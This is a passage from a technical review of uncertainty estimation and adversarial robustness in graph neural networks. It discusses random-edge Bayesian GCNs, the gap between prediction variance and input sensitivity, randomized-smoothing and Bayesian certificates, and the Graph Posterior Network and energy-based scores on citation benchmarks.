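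Node copying is also partly circular, because it relies on the first GCN's predictions. If an attack has already made that GCN misclassify a paper, copying by predicted topic gives the paper neighbours from the wrong topic in every sample. The samples could then all lead to the same misclassification. To avoid this problem in their defence against attacks, Regol and colleagues choose similar nodes using learned representations that do not depend on predicted topics.

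That defence nearly provides the missing test of resampling alone. It trains one GCN on the attacked graph, keeps its weights fixed, and averages its predictions for the attacked nodes over copied neighbourhoods. In one test, the attack replaced half of each target's same-topic neighbours with random papers on other topics. The defence raised accuracy on the targets from 53.4% to 57.5% on Cora and from 45.5% to 50.1% on Citeseer. When the attack replaced three quarters of these neighbours, the gains were 6.4 points on Cora and about 7 on Citeseer.

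Resampling the graph therefore helps even without random weights. These gains are smaller than those of Zhang and colleagues' Bayesian GCN, which beat the ordinary GCN by 14 and 23.5 points after an attack. But the sampling methods differ, and Regol and colleagues' defence has the advantage of using information about which nodes the attack changed.

### A separate probability for every edge

Elinas, Bonilla and Tiao (2019), in *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data*, treat only the edges as random and give each weight a single value, the reverse of an ordinary Bayesian GNN. They describe the method of Zhang and colleagues as "more like an ensemble", because its distribution over graphs does not depend on features or labels.

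The prior gives one probability to every link in the observed graph and another to every absent link. The approximate posterior, q, has a separate probability for each pair of nodes. Training maximizes an ELBO like the one for variational weights, with the graph in place of the weights, so the KL term keeps the link probabilities close to their prior values. Sampled links take values between 0 and 1 during training, like the masks in *Concrete Dropout*, so that gradients can adjust their probabilities. Unlike the block model, this method can represent uncertainty about one particular link, because the prior depends on whether that link was observed and the labels can then lower its probability.

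Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, however, and its few labels contain little information about most of them. In a run on Citeseer where Elinas and colleagues built the initial graph from text similarity, only 3,046 of about 5.5 million possible links ended up with probabilities more than 0.02 away from their priors.

They also had to reduce the weight of the KL term to keep the posterior from collapsing onto the prior. The labels then have more influence than Bayes' rule would give them, so the edge probabilities may not be calibrated. According to *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty* (2024), earlier work on learning random graphs had not studied whether the learned probabilities were calibrated.

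To test robustness, Elinas and colleagues added or removed edges before training, using an attack that damages the graph in general rather than targeting the classifier. Adding 5,000 false edges roughly doubled the number of edges in Cora and Citeseer. All methods lost accuracy, but theirs was the most robust, ahead of the method of Zhang and colleagues and a GCN designed to resist attacks. In an example from Citeseer, most of the false edges received lower probabilities than before. This is encouraging, but they did not measure how well the probabilities distinguish false edges from real ones across the whole graph.

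### Carrying link probabilities through the network

*A General Framework for quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic uncertainty* (Munikoti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the link probabilities and the amount of noise in the features are already known. It represents each feature by a mean and a variance and calculates how both change from layer to layer, instead of sampling graphs. This technique, called assumed density filtering, treats the output of every layer as independent Gaussians.

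Dropout supplies the epistemic part. With T passes, where μₜ and vₜ are the mean and variance that the network outputs on pass t, the total is

(1/T) Σₜ [vₜ + (μₜ − μ̄)²]

Here μ̄ is the average of the means. The first part is the average propagated variance, which they call aleatoric, and the second is the spread between passes.

Their rule for message passing leaves out much of the doubt about links. Ignoring the learned weights and the averaging, a neighbour with mean μ and variance v, joined by a link of probability p, adds pμ to the mean and p²v to the variance. But if the link is really present with probability p and absent otherwise, the variance should be

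pv + p(1 − p)μ²

Suppose the link exists with probability p = 0.5 and the neighbour's feature is exactly 1. The message is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25, but the rule gives zero. The rule treats p as a known link weight, so it propagates noise in the features but not uncertainty about whether the link exists.

The experiments do not show this, because they vary only the feature noise. On Cora, accuracy fell from 98.0% without noise to 61.2% at the highest noise level. The output variance rose from 0.12 at the lowest noise level to 0.57 at the highest. The method receives the noise variance as an input, so this increase does not mean that it detected the noise.

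Munikoti and colleagues also followed three PubMed papers individually. At the highest noise level, the network still classified two of them correctly, with variances of 0.017 and 0.022, but misclassified the third, with a variance of only 0.006. Judged by variance, the wrong prediction would have seemed the most certain of the three, although three papers are too few to support a general conclusion.

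### Is doubt about an edge aleatoric or epistemic?

Munikoti and colleagues classify uncertainty about edges as aleatoric. One of their examples is a protein network whose edges come from error-prone laboratory experiments. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* attributes aleatoric uncertainty to incomplete data, such as missing edges, and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of knowledge about, for example, a graph's topology. A missing edge seems to fit both descriptions.

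Uncertainty about an edge in a citation graph is best described as epistemic, because checking the paper's reference list would settle whether the citation exists. More labelled papers would help only indirectly, by showing which topics tend to cite each other. If the links are random events, such as which people meet on a given day, uncertainty about future links is partly aleatoric, because it would remain even with perfect records of the past. A model that takes fixed link probabilities as inputs cannot distinguish the two cases.

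The classification can greatly change the reported epistemic share, even though the predictions stay the same. In the example of P with and without its false link, the total variance of the label is 0.24. If the graph counts as part of the uncertain model, the epistemic part is 0.069, or 29% of the total. If the graph counts as part of the random data, the predictions for the two graphs are first averaged for each weight, which gives 58%, 62% and 62%. The variance of these averages is below 0.001, so the epistemic part is less than 1% of the total. Reporting the variance between graphs separately avoids this problem.

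### Work since 2025

Recent papers on other methods still cite the old difficulties. Tolloso and Bacciu, for example, say that Bayesian GNNs need a lot of computation and that suitable priors for graph structures are hard to define.

*From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes generative flow networks, which might solve the sampling problem. Such a network learns to generate each graph G with probability proportional to p(D | G) p(G), and therefore to its posterior probability, so once trained it could supply the samples that Pal and colleagues had to give up. For node classification, though, calculating p(D | G) requires averaging over the weights of a GNN, so training would require a lot of computation.

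In *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) combine resampled graphs with ensembles. They estimate the probability of each edge from the links of similar nodes, draw 25 graphs from these probabilities, and train four networks on each graph, starting from different random weights. The nodes keep their features and labels. Mutual information then splits into disagreement between graphs and disagreement between networks trained on the same graph, much like the 0.063 and 0.006 in the example of P.

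In their view, observing only one finite graph creates epistemic uncertainty, which should therefore shrink as the graph grows. To test this, they generated artificial graphs of 500 to 10,000 nodes so that each larger graph gives more information about the same underlying process. On one type of graph, the epistemic uncertainty of their GCN ensembles fell by 94% from the smallest size to the largest. For GAT, a GNN that learns how much attention to give each neighbour, it fell by 61%. Ordinary ensembles of ten networks, all trained on the observed graph, showed no consistent decrease. The epistemic uncertainty estimated by *Graph Posterior Network*, which does not sample networks, also stayed roughly constant.

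Resampling added a second source of variance, but it also reduced the disagreement between networks trained on the same graph. The results were less clear on a second type of graph, where the uncertainty of the GAT ensembles fell less and sometimes rose. Meneghini and colleagues have no proof that the method works in general, and they point out that the standard real-world datasets are unsuitable for testing it because those graphs do not grow in a known way.

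The experiments also contain no false edges. The resampling estimates edge probabilities from the graph it receives, so if an attacker has added many edges between two groups of papers, the sampled graphs will tend to contain edges between those groups too. The networks could then make similar predictions that all reflect the attacker's changes.

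## How variance over weights differs from sensitivity to inputs

Prediction variance measures how much the model's output varies when we keep the input fixed and change the weights. Sensitivity measures how far the predictive mean moves when we change the input and keep the distribution over weights fixed. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other, so changing the input can easily alter a prediction with low variance and barely affect one with high variance.

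### Two changes of the same size

Suppose a classifier has two features and computes the score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It predicts the positive class if the mean score is above zero. The weights are independent, with means of 4 and 0 and variances of 0.01 and 1, so

E[z] = 4x₁

Var(z) = 0.01x₁² + x₂²

Variances like these arise if the first feature is common in the training data and the second never occurs there, so the second feature's weight keeps its prior distribution.

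| Input | Mean score | Variance of the score | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 1.2 | 0.0009 | Positive |
| (−0.2, 0) | −0.8 | 0.0004 | Negative |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.2509 | Positive |

Moving the input from (0.3, 0) to (−0.2, 0) reverses the prediction, yet the variance falls by more than half. Moving it the same distance from (0.3, 0) to (0.3, 0.5) leaves the mean score at 1.2 but makes the variance 279 times as large. A detector that flags variances above 0.01 would therefore miss the reversal and flag the harmless change.

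Converting the scores into probabilities makes little difference. The move to (−0.2, 0) lowers the probability of the positive class from 77% to 31% and also reduces its variance. At (0.3, 0.5), averaging over the wider spread of scores lowers the mean probability from 77% to about 76%. The mean probability cannot fall below 50% there, because the scores are symmetric around a positive value.

Other numbers would give a more extreme result. If the mean of the first weight were 400 instead of 4, the move to (−0.2, 0) would change the score by 200 instead of 2, and the variances would stay the same. If instead the variance of the second weight were 100, the variance at (0.3, 0.5) would be about 25, and the mean score would still be 1.2.

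Variance over weights and sensitivity to inputs are connected if all sampled networks share a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that each network's output changes by at most L times the length of the change in the input. The standard deviation across networks then also changes by at most that amount. But this assumption is already a limit on sensitivity, and a low variance at one input does not imply it.

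### When variance and sensitivity rise together

If the input changes by δ, a network with weights w changes its score by w·δ. With μ for the mean weights and C for their covariance matrix, the average squared change is

E[(w·δ)²] = (μ·δ)² + δᵀCδ

The term (μ·δ)² measures the shift that all the sampled networks share, and δᵀCδ measures how much their shifts differ. For the move to (−0.2, 0), the shared shift contributes 4 and the differences only 0.0025, so practically all the networks reverse their predictions. For the move to (0.3, 0.5), the shared shift contributes nothing and the differences 0.25.

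A harmful change therefore raises the variance if it is in a direction that the training data left undetermined. Suppose the second weight has a mean of −3 instead of 0, perhaps because training never moved it from its random starting value. The move to (0.3, 0.5) then lowers the mean score from 1.2 to −0.3, while the variance rises to 0.2509 as before. The prediction is now wrong, but about 27% of the sampled networks still give the positive class, and this disagreement is a useful warning.

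On a citation graph, adding words to a paper might raise the prediction's variance over the weights if those words never occurred near a labelled paper. Adding common words from another topic need not raise it, because the labels already determine how those words affect the prediction. An attacker who knows the model can choose which kind of words to add.

### Adding neighbours from the wrong class

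The same thing can happen through edges. Suppose a node averages three values of +1, its own and those of two neighbours, and an attacker adds k neighbours with a value of −1. The average becomes

(3 − k) / (3 + k)

The average is 0 for k = 3 and −0.8 for k = 27. Suppose the network multiplies the average by 4 and adds a constant that is equally likely to be −0.5 or +0.5. The constant is the only uncertain weight, so each k has two possible predictions.

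| Added neighbours | Average | Probability of the correct class | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97% or 99% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 82% or 92% | 0.0028 |
| 3 | 0 | 38% or 62% | 0.0150 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 8% or 18% | 0.0028 |
| 27 | −0.8 | 2% or 6% | 0.0004 |

A small change to the inputs leaves the node between the two classes, where a slight difference in the weights decides the label, so the variance rises. A large change places the node among ordinary members of the wrong class, and the variance falls again. The variance is the same with one added neighbour as with nine, although the prediction is correct with one and wrong with nine.

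A genuine member of the −1 class also has an average of −0.8 if nine of its ten values are −1. Averaging makes this node identical to the one with 27 false neighbours, so no later weights can give them different variances. A network that adds the values instead would get −8 and −24, and could in principle distinguish them.

Variance looks better against an attacker with a small budget, though some attacks within that budget still leave it low. In their experiment, Zügner and colleagues limited Nettack to two more changes than the target has links, which would allow four changes here. Adding four neighbours gives an average of −0.14 and a variance of 0.013, which is close to the peak. Replacing both original neighbours with false ones also takes four changes, but gives an average of −0.33 and a variance of only 0.007.

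### Sampling perturbed inputs

Measuring sensitivity does not require a distribution over weights. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, train an ordinary network for two classes and then run it on several altered copies of each test input. They produce the copies with the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack:

x_ε = x + ε sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J is the training loss for input x and label y. Its gradient shows how the loss changes with each feature, and the attack changes every feature by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The true labels of test inputs are unknown, so Alarab and Prakoonwit label every test input as class 0. They then vary ε in equal steps from −ε_max to ε_max, which moves the input through the region around its original value. This gives about 20 predictions, from which they calculate mutual information.

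The formula for mutual information is the same as with sampled weights, but the result means something different. All 20 predictions come from one set of weights, so the score mainly reflects how close the input is to the decision boundary. In the linear example with weights (4, 0) and ε_max = 0.1, the probabilities range from 69% to 83% at (0.3, 0) and from 23% to 40% at (−0.2, 0). The harmful move slightly widens the range, whereas it lowered the variance over weights. The range at (0.3, 0.5) is the same as at (0.3, 0) because the second feature has a weight of zero.

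Alarab and Prakoonwit argue that their method catches errors where classes overlap. Dropout only shifts the boundary a little, so a misclassified input some distance from it stays on the wrong side in every pass. Their method moves the input, which can then reach the boundary from further away. This also makes more correct predictions uncertain, and increasing ε_max worsens the problem.

They tested the method on Bitcoin transactions, a minority of them illicit, using a network without message passing. Its AUROC for identifying wrong predictions was 80%, compared with at most 75% for Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods. On Ethereum accounts, some of them fraudulent, it reached 88%, again the highest. However, they chose ε_max to maximize this AUROC on validation data, which may have favoured their method. The best value was 0.1 for Bitcoin and 0.00081 for Ethereum, so the setting does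 not carry over between datasets.

They also describe the method as a special case of an approximate Bayesian model. In a single layer, changing weight w_k by δw_k has the same effect as changing input x_k by δx_k if

δx_k / x_k = δw_k / w_k

They say that very small perturbations satisfy this condition, but making both changes small does not make the two ratios equal. In the linear example at (0.3, 0.5), for instance, changing the second weight alters the score, but changing the second feature does not, because its mean weight is zero.

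*Uncertainty estimation-based adversarial attacks* (Alarab and Prakoonwit, 2023) later applied the method to several GNNs. On the Bitcoin data and a GitHub graph, the method again outperformed the other uncertainty methods tested. This is evidence that sensitivity can help find errors on graphs. A low score is no guarantee, however, because the method tries only a few inputs along a single line, and a change in another direction might still reverse the prediction. The node with 27 false neighbours would also get a low score unless ε_max were large, since its average is far from the boundary.

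### Randomized smoothing

A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is safe, since a better attack might succeed. Gosch and colleagues explain that attacks give upper bounds on robustness, while certificates give lower bounds. Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get a certificate from random perturbations, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for it.

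The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every feature, runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. Suppose the classifier gives this class with probability p_A, which is above one half. The answer then stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

R = s Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, and length is the square root of the sum of squared changes. For s = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64.

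The proof considers the worst classifier that would give the same p_A. For a change δ, this is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ. On noisy copies of the changed input, it gives the original class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/s)

This is above one half exactly when |δ| is less than R, and any other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. The proof makes no assumption about the network's structure.

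For the linear example with weights (4, 0) and s = 0.5, the input (0.3, 0) keeps its class for 73% of noise samples. This gives a radius of 0.3, which is the input's exact distance from the boundary. The radius is 0.2 at (−0.2, 0) and 0.3 at (0.3, 0.5), so it does not follow the variance over weights.

Averaging over weights gives no such radius. When an input changes, the distribution of its noisy copies shifts by a known distance, and the proof compares the old distribution with the new one. But the same change can affect the sampled networks' predictions in any way. The theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so one can smooth a Bayesian network, but the guarantee still comes from the noise in the inputs.

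Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so one estimates a lower bound from a finite number of copies, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. If 50 copies all give the same class, the lower bound at 99% confidence is only 0.912. With s = 0.5, the radius is then 0.68. With 100,000 copies that all give the same class, it would be just under 2.

Larger radii also require more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, an image dataset, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of images correctly with s = 0.25, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, they needed s = 1, and the two figures fell to 44% and 12%.

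A certificate shows that the label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If an input is deep inside the wrong class, smoothing can certify the wrong label with a large radius.

### Adding and deleting edges at random

Gaussian noise does not suit edges, which are either present or absent. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) instead add and delete edges at random and take a GNN's most common prediction across the resulting graphs. Using the same probability for both would destroy the structure of most real graphs. In a version of Cora with 2,810 papers, adding each absent link with a probability of 1% would give every paper about 28 random links, when the average paper has six. Their method therefore adds edges with a low probability and deletes them with a much higher one.

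The simplest version only deletes edges. Suppose it removes each edge with probability 0.6, and the GNN gives a node the correct class on 90% of the resulting graphs. If an attacker adds one edge, the noise removes it 60% of the time, and in those cases the graphs have the same distribution as before the attack. The correct class therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is a majority. With two added edges, the bound falls to 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.32, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

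Deletions are easier to certify. If the attacker deletes r edges, the noise would have removed all of them anyway with probability 0.6ʳ. The GNN misclassifies the node on 10% of the noisy graphs, and in the worst case all of these are graphs from which the noise removed those r edges. The correct class then keeps a probability of at least 1 − 0.1/0.6ʳ. This is 0.54 for three deletions and 0.23 for four, so the node has a guarantee against three deletions but only one addition.

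A guarantee against deletions also helps if the attack has already happened. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the clean graph may be among the graphs the certificate covers. If an attacker has added at most three edges and the prediction is certified against three deletions, the clean graph would have led to the same prediction.

When the noise both adds and deletes edges, the calculation groups all possible graphs by how many of the attacker's changes the noise reproduces. The number of groups is one more than the number of changes, so the amount of computation in this step does not depend on the size of the graph. Sampling still takes a lot of computation, since the experiments used a million random graphs to get 99% confidence.

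The same technique works for word features. With separate probabilities for adding and deleting words, a GCN's predictions could be certified against an average of about 10 deleted words or 3.4 added words, compared with 2 of either when both probabilities were the same. Predictions were harder to certify against changes to edges than changes to words, and hardest against added edges. Bojchevski and colleagues explain that most nodes have few neighbours, so a few false ones can outweigh them. They conclude that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the graph's structure.

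*AGNNCert* (2025) replaces the probabilistic guarantee with a deterministic one by dividing the graph into subgraphs. It certifies some node predictions against up to 200 arbitrary changes to edges, nodes or features. As with smoothing, stronger guarantees reduce accuracy.

### Guarantees for networks with random weights

One can also ask how likely a network drawn from a Bayesian neural network's posterior is to be robust. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate this probability by repeatedly sampling a set of weights and using an existing verification tool to check whether any input within a given region changes that network's output by more than a tolerance. The estimate is the share of sampled networks for which no input does.

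To keep the error of the estimate below θ, except with probability γ, it is enough to sample

n > log(2/γ) / (2θ²)

networks. They set both values to 0.075, which requires 292 samples, or fewer than 200 if the probability turns out to be close to 0 or 1. The result is a guarantee about the accuracy of the estimate, so it can just as well show that most sampled networks are fragile.

In tests on handwritten digits by Cardelli and colleagues, dropout networks behaved almost deterministically. As the region grew, the estimated probability jumped from 1 to 0 because nearly all the networks passed or failed together. The probability changed gradually with variational weights and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method that makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. The researchers suggest that dropout may underestimate the uncertainty about the weights under attack.

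*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes probabilistic robustness, the probability that a sampled network is robust, from decision robustness, which concerns the decision based on the predictive mean. Probabilistic robustness does not describe the averaged prediction. Suppose three equally likely networks each give the correct class a probability of 0.1 at one input in the region and 0.9 everywhere else. If the three weak points are different, none of the networks is robust, but their average probability for the correct class never falls below 0.63.

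Conversely, most sampled networks can be robust when the averaged decision is not. If 60% of the networks always give the correct class a probability of at least 0.51, but the rest give it 0.01 at some input, the average at that input can be as low as 0.31.

Wicker and colleagues calculate guaranteed bounds for both kinds of robustness over the whole approximate posterior. They divide part of the weight space into boxes and, for each box, find the lowest probability of the correct class across all weights in the box and all inputs in the region. For example, if two boxes contain 50% and 40% of the posterior and their lowest probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the predictive mean is at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.73, counting the remaining 10% of the posterior as zero. With a finite set of sampled networks, each box shrinks to a single network, and the guarantee covers the average prediction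 of that set.

The same calculation can certify that a model stays uncertain. For a nonsense traffic sign, Wicker and colleagues showed that no class could reach a probability of 0.75, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 2/255. This is the closest any of these methods comes to guaranteeing a warning, but it concerns the predictive mean, not the prediction variance.

High variance in the weights makes such bounds harder to calculate. According to *BNN-DP* (2023), earlier certification methods did not scale to networks where this variance was more than negligible. Its method works through the network one layer at a time. On pictures of clothing, it improved the certified lower bound by 93% on average over an earlier method. None of these three studies tested graphs.

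### Certificates from uncertain features

Chernikova, Laber and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks*, derive a certificate for GNNs that needs no random sampling. The weights are fixed, and each node feature has a Gaussian distribution that represents measurement noise. Like Munikoti and colleagues, they carry means and variances through the layers, but they also include covariances. This gives a mean and a covariance for each node's class scores.

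For each wrong class, let m be the mean margin by which the correct class's score is higher, and t the standard deviation of this margin. A change of length ε in the features can reduce the margin by at most √2 L ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, whatever the shape of its distribution. To keep the probability of misclassification below q, the change must satisfy

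ε < [m − t√((1 − q)/q)] / (√2 L)

The certified radius is the smallest of these limits over all wrong classes. It guarantees that a change of that length in the features leaves the prediction correct with at least the chosen probability. The guarantee does not cover changes to edges.

The formula is conservative. Chernikova and colleagues allow a total error of 5%, divided equally among the classes, so q is 0.7% for Cora's seven topics. The mean margin must then be almost 12 standard deviations, although 2.5 would be enough if the margin were Gaussian. The Lipschitz constant reduces the radius further. A three-layer GCN on Cora had a constant of 507, so a margin of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give a radius of only 0.005.

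Across seven real graphs, the method certified an average of 49% to 56% of correctly classified nodes, depending on how it calculated the means and variances. Randomized smoothing certified 99%, but it certifies the majority vote over noisy copies, while Chernikova and colleagues certify the original network. On small graphs, their method took 2 to 27 seconds, compared with almost ten minutes for smoothing. On larger graphs, only the fastest version of their method was quicker than smoothing.

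The stated probability depends on approximations, since the exact means and variances after a non-linear function are usually unavailable. The certificate also leaves out uncertainty about the weights. A larger variance in the features shortens the certified radius only because the formula combines it with the mean margin and a limit on the network's sensitivity.

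## Tests on noisy features and unfamiliar classes

Researchers usually test an uncertainty score on a graph by making some nodes abnormal and checking whether the score distinguishes them from the rest. They either replace the features of these nodes with noise or withhold whole classes from training, so that the network must classify nodes whose correct class was missing from training. The noise is random rather than chosen by an attacker.

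Stadler and colleagues developed the test design that later studies build on. Their main example is CoraML, a variant of Cora with 2,995 papers on seven topics. To create unfamiliar classes, they withheld the labels of three topics (45% of the papers) but left the papers and their citations in the graph. A good uncertainty score should rank papers on these topics above the rest.

Each noise test replaced the features of one paper, left all other papers unchanged, and compared the paper's uncertainty with and without the noise. The milder noise switches each of the 2,879 word features on with a probability of one half. It is mild only in that every feature is still 0 or 1, since it raises the number of these words in a typical paper from about 50 to about 1,440. The extreme noise draws each feature from a standard normal distribution, which gives negative and fractional values that no real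 paper has.

### Dropout and ensembles on CoraML

For dropout and ensembles, the epistemic score was the prediction variance, summed over the classes. The score labelled aleatoric was simply the highest class probability in the predictive mean, with a low probability counting as high uncertainty. (By the definitions used earlier, this measures total uncertainty.)

| Test | Method | Accuracy on noisy papers | AUROC, aleatoric | AUROC, epistemic |
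|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld topics | Dropout | – | 81.3% | 71.7% |
| Withheld topics | Ensemble | – | 81.9% | 74.2% |
| Mild noise | Dropout | 77.8% | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| Mild noise | Ensemble | 78.0% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| Extreme noise | Dropout | 18.3% | 40.5% | 71.1% |
| Extreme noise | Ensemble | 21.0% | 33.7% | 64.9% |

On the withheld topics, variance was clearly better than chance but worse than the plain class probability. Sampling did not improve the class probability much, since a single GCN's class probability already reached 81.7%.

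The 50.4% under mild noise looks like a complete failure, but the network still classified 78% of the noisy papers correctly. Suppose a score were high on every wrong prediction and low on every correct one. Its AUROC for finding noisy papers would be

½ + (e₁ − e₀)/2

where e₁ is the error rate on noisy papers and e₀ the error rate on intact ones. If e₀ were 15%, a perfect error detector would score only about 54% under mild noise. A result near 50% therefore says little about whether variance finds errors.

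Under extreme noise, the same perfect error detector would score about 83%, well above dropout's 71.1%. The network misclassified more than 80% of the noisy papers, yet in 29% of pairs the intact paper had the higher variance. Variance is still more useful in this test than in the others. The aleatoric scores are below 50%, so the networks were usually more confident about noisy papers than intact ones. Variance also beat class probability under extreme noise on the other two graphs for which Stadler and colleagues give detailed results, a network of products and a large citation network.

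### How message passing repairs or spreads noise

Suppose a GNN classifies a paper by averaging its value with those of its five neighbours, and all six values are +1 for the correct topic. If mild noise changes the paper's own value to −1, the average falls to 0.67 and the prediction is still correct. Low uncertainty is appropriate here because the neighbours' values outweigh the noise, but a test that counts the paper as abnormal will penalize the model for that low uncertainty.

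If extreme noise changes the value to −20, the average becomes −2.5. The prediction is now wrong, and the network is more confident than before because the average is further from the boundary between the classes. Each neighbour of the noisy paper also gets an average of −2.5 if it has five neighbours and the other four are clean, so one noisy paper can cause six wrong predictions.

Stadler and colleagues observed this spread when they added extreme noise to many nodes of CoraML at once. With 20% of the nodes corrupted, the accuracy of the existing methods fell by more than 50%. At that rate, a node with five neighbours has a 74% chance that it or at least one neighbour is noisy, and a second layer also brings in noise from the neighbours' neighbours.

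The existing methods' average certainty also rose as their accuracy fell, when it should have fallen too. This seems to conflict with the higher variance for individual noisy papers. One possible explanation is that the averages use the confidence measure for sampled predictions, which is the reciprocal of the variance, so a few nodes with almost no variance could dominate them.

Random changes to the edges, by contrast, raised aleatoric uncertainty for all the models, as one would expect when more neighbours belong to conflicting classes.

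The number of message-passing steps matters even without added noise. In *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the depth at which a GNN gave the correct class its highest probability varied by class on the Citeseer citation network. This depth was two layers for one class, eight for three others and ten for another. Deeper networks also made a larger share of high-risk predictions, so adding layers does not always help.

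### The Graph Posterior Network

The expectations described earlier for conflicting neighbours and unusual vocabulary come from three axioms that Stadler and colleagues proposed for homophilic graphs, all else being equal:

1. Without neighbours, a node's prediction should depend only on its own features, and features less like those in training should give higher uncertainty.
2. If a node's own features give an epistemically more certain prediction, its neighbours' predictions should become more certain too.
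3. A node should have higher aleatoric uncertainty if its neighbours are ambiguous on their own or conflict with one another.

Their Graph Posterior Network (GPN) satisfies the axioms, under mild assumptions, by counting evidence. It does not sample weights, and one pass gives both the prediction and its uncertainty:

1. An encoder turns each node's features into a short vector, ignoring the edges.
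2. For each class, a learned density model estimates how common such vectors are. Multiplying the density by a fixed budget gives a pseudo-count, roughly the number of observations of that class that the features are worth.
3. Message passing replaces each node's pseudo-counts with a weighted sum of the pseudo-counts across the graph, with larger weights for nodes that are better connected to it.
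4. The network adds a prior count of 1 for each class. The predicted probability of a class is its share of the total count, and a low total means high epistemic uncertainty.

If βᵤ,c is node u's pseudo-count for class c and Πᵥᵤ is the weight of node u in node v's sum, then

αᵥ,c = 1 + Σᵤ Πᵥᵤ βᵤ,c

pᵥ,c = αᵥ,c / Σₖ αᵥ,ₖ

A GCN averages the raw features of neighbouring nodes, so one extreme value can dominate the result. GPN scores each node's features by familiarity before combining nodes. Noisy features get pseudo-counts close to zero, so a noisy node adds almost nothing to its neighbours' pseudo-counts.

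The following example has two classes. Paper P's own counts have a weight of 0.2, and those of each of two neighbours have a weight of 0.4. Familiar features are equivalent to 20 observations of one class.

| Situation | P's own evidence | Counts after message passing | Probability of class 1 | Total with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three papers familiar, class 1 | 20 | 20, 0 | 95% | 22 |
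| P noisy | 0 | 16, 0 | 94% | 18 |
| P noisy, neighbours in different classes | 0 | 8, 8 | 50% | 18 |
| All three papers noisy | 0 | 0, 0 | 50% | 2 |

Noise in P's features hardly changes the prediction or the total, but it reduces P's own evidence from 20 to 0. When the neighbours disagree, only the aleatoric uncertainty rises. When all three papers are noisy, the network's prediction returns to the prior.

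The counts also define a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, whose variance is p(1 − p) divided by the total plus one. The variance is 0.013 in the third row and rises to 0.083 in the last, the value under complete ignorance. It is computed from a count of evidence rather than from disagreement between networks.

On CoraML, the score from P's own evidence, without neighbours, had an AUROC of 89.5% under mild noise and 100% under extreme noise. After message passing, the AUROC was only 55.2% and 56.5%, but accuracy on the noisy papers was 81.0% and 81.5%. These low AUROCs are largely appropriate, because information from the neighbours had corrected most of the predictions. On the withheld topics, message passing raised the AUROC from 81.0% to 86.3%. Papers on an unfamiliar topic tend to cite each other, so message passing combines their low counts with other low counts.

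GPN also lost less than 5% of its accuracy when 80% of the nodes were noisy, and its average confidence fell. (The text of the study has its "uncertainty" falling, but this is probably a slip, since it describes the result as desirable and contrasts it with methods that became more certain.)

The method has limits that matter for its use as a warning:

- It assumes homophily. On a graph where linked nodes usually differ, evidence from neighbours supports the wrong class.
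- The proof covers only features that are extremely far from the training data, and promises nothing about slightly unusual ones.
- The encoder may discard features that do not help classification, and the density model cannot detect anything odd in them.

"Mild" noise makes nodes look more unusual in some networks than in others. On the product network, GPN's score without neighbours reached only 75.2%, probably because an ordinary product already has about 259 of the 745 words, and the noise raises this only to about 373.

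### Energy at several scales

GPN leaves the user with two epistemic scores, each of which works for only some kinds of abnormality. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, combine several scales into a single score, which they can add to a trained GNN. It starts from the class scores f_c that the network produces before the softmax and calculates an energy:

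E = −log Σ_c exp(f_c)

The energy is low if at least one class has a high score, and high if none does. The method adds up three versions of this energy. The first uses only the node's own features, the second averages the neighbours' class scores before calculating the energy, and the third calculates each node's energy and then averages over the neighbourhood.

When neighbours conflict, it matters whether the class scores are averaged before or after the energy is calculated. If two neighbours have class scores of (4, 0) and (0, 4), averaging the scores first gives (2, 2) and an energy of −2.7. Calculating the energies first gives −4.0 for each neighbour, so their average is also −4.0. Only the first method reflects the conflict, but it does so in the epistemic score, whereas such conflict is aleatoric under the axioms of Stadler and colleagues.

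Plain energy is unreliable far from the training data, because class scores can grow without limit there. In the 2021 tests, it had an AUROC of 0.3% under extreme noise, meaning that noisy papers almost always scored as more familiar than intact ones. Fuchsgruber and colleagues correct this with a penalty that grows as a node's hidden features move away from those of the training nodes.

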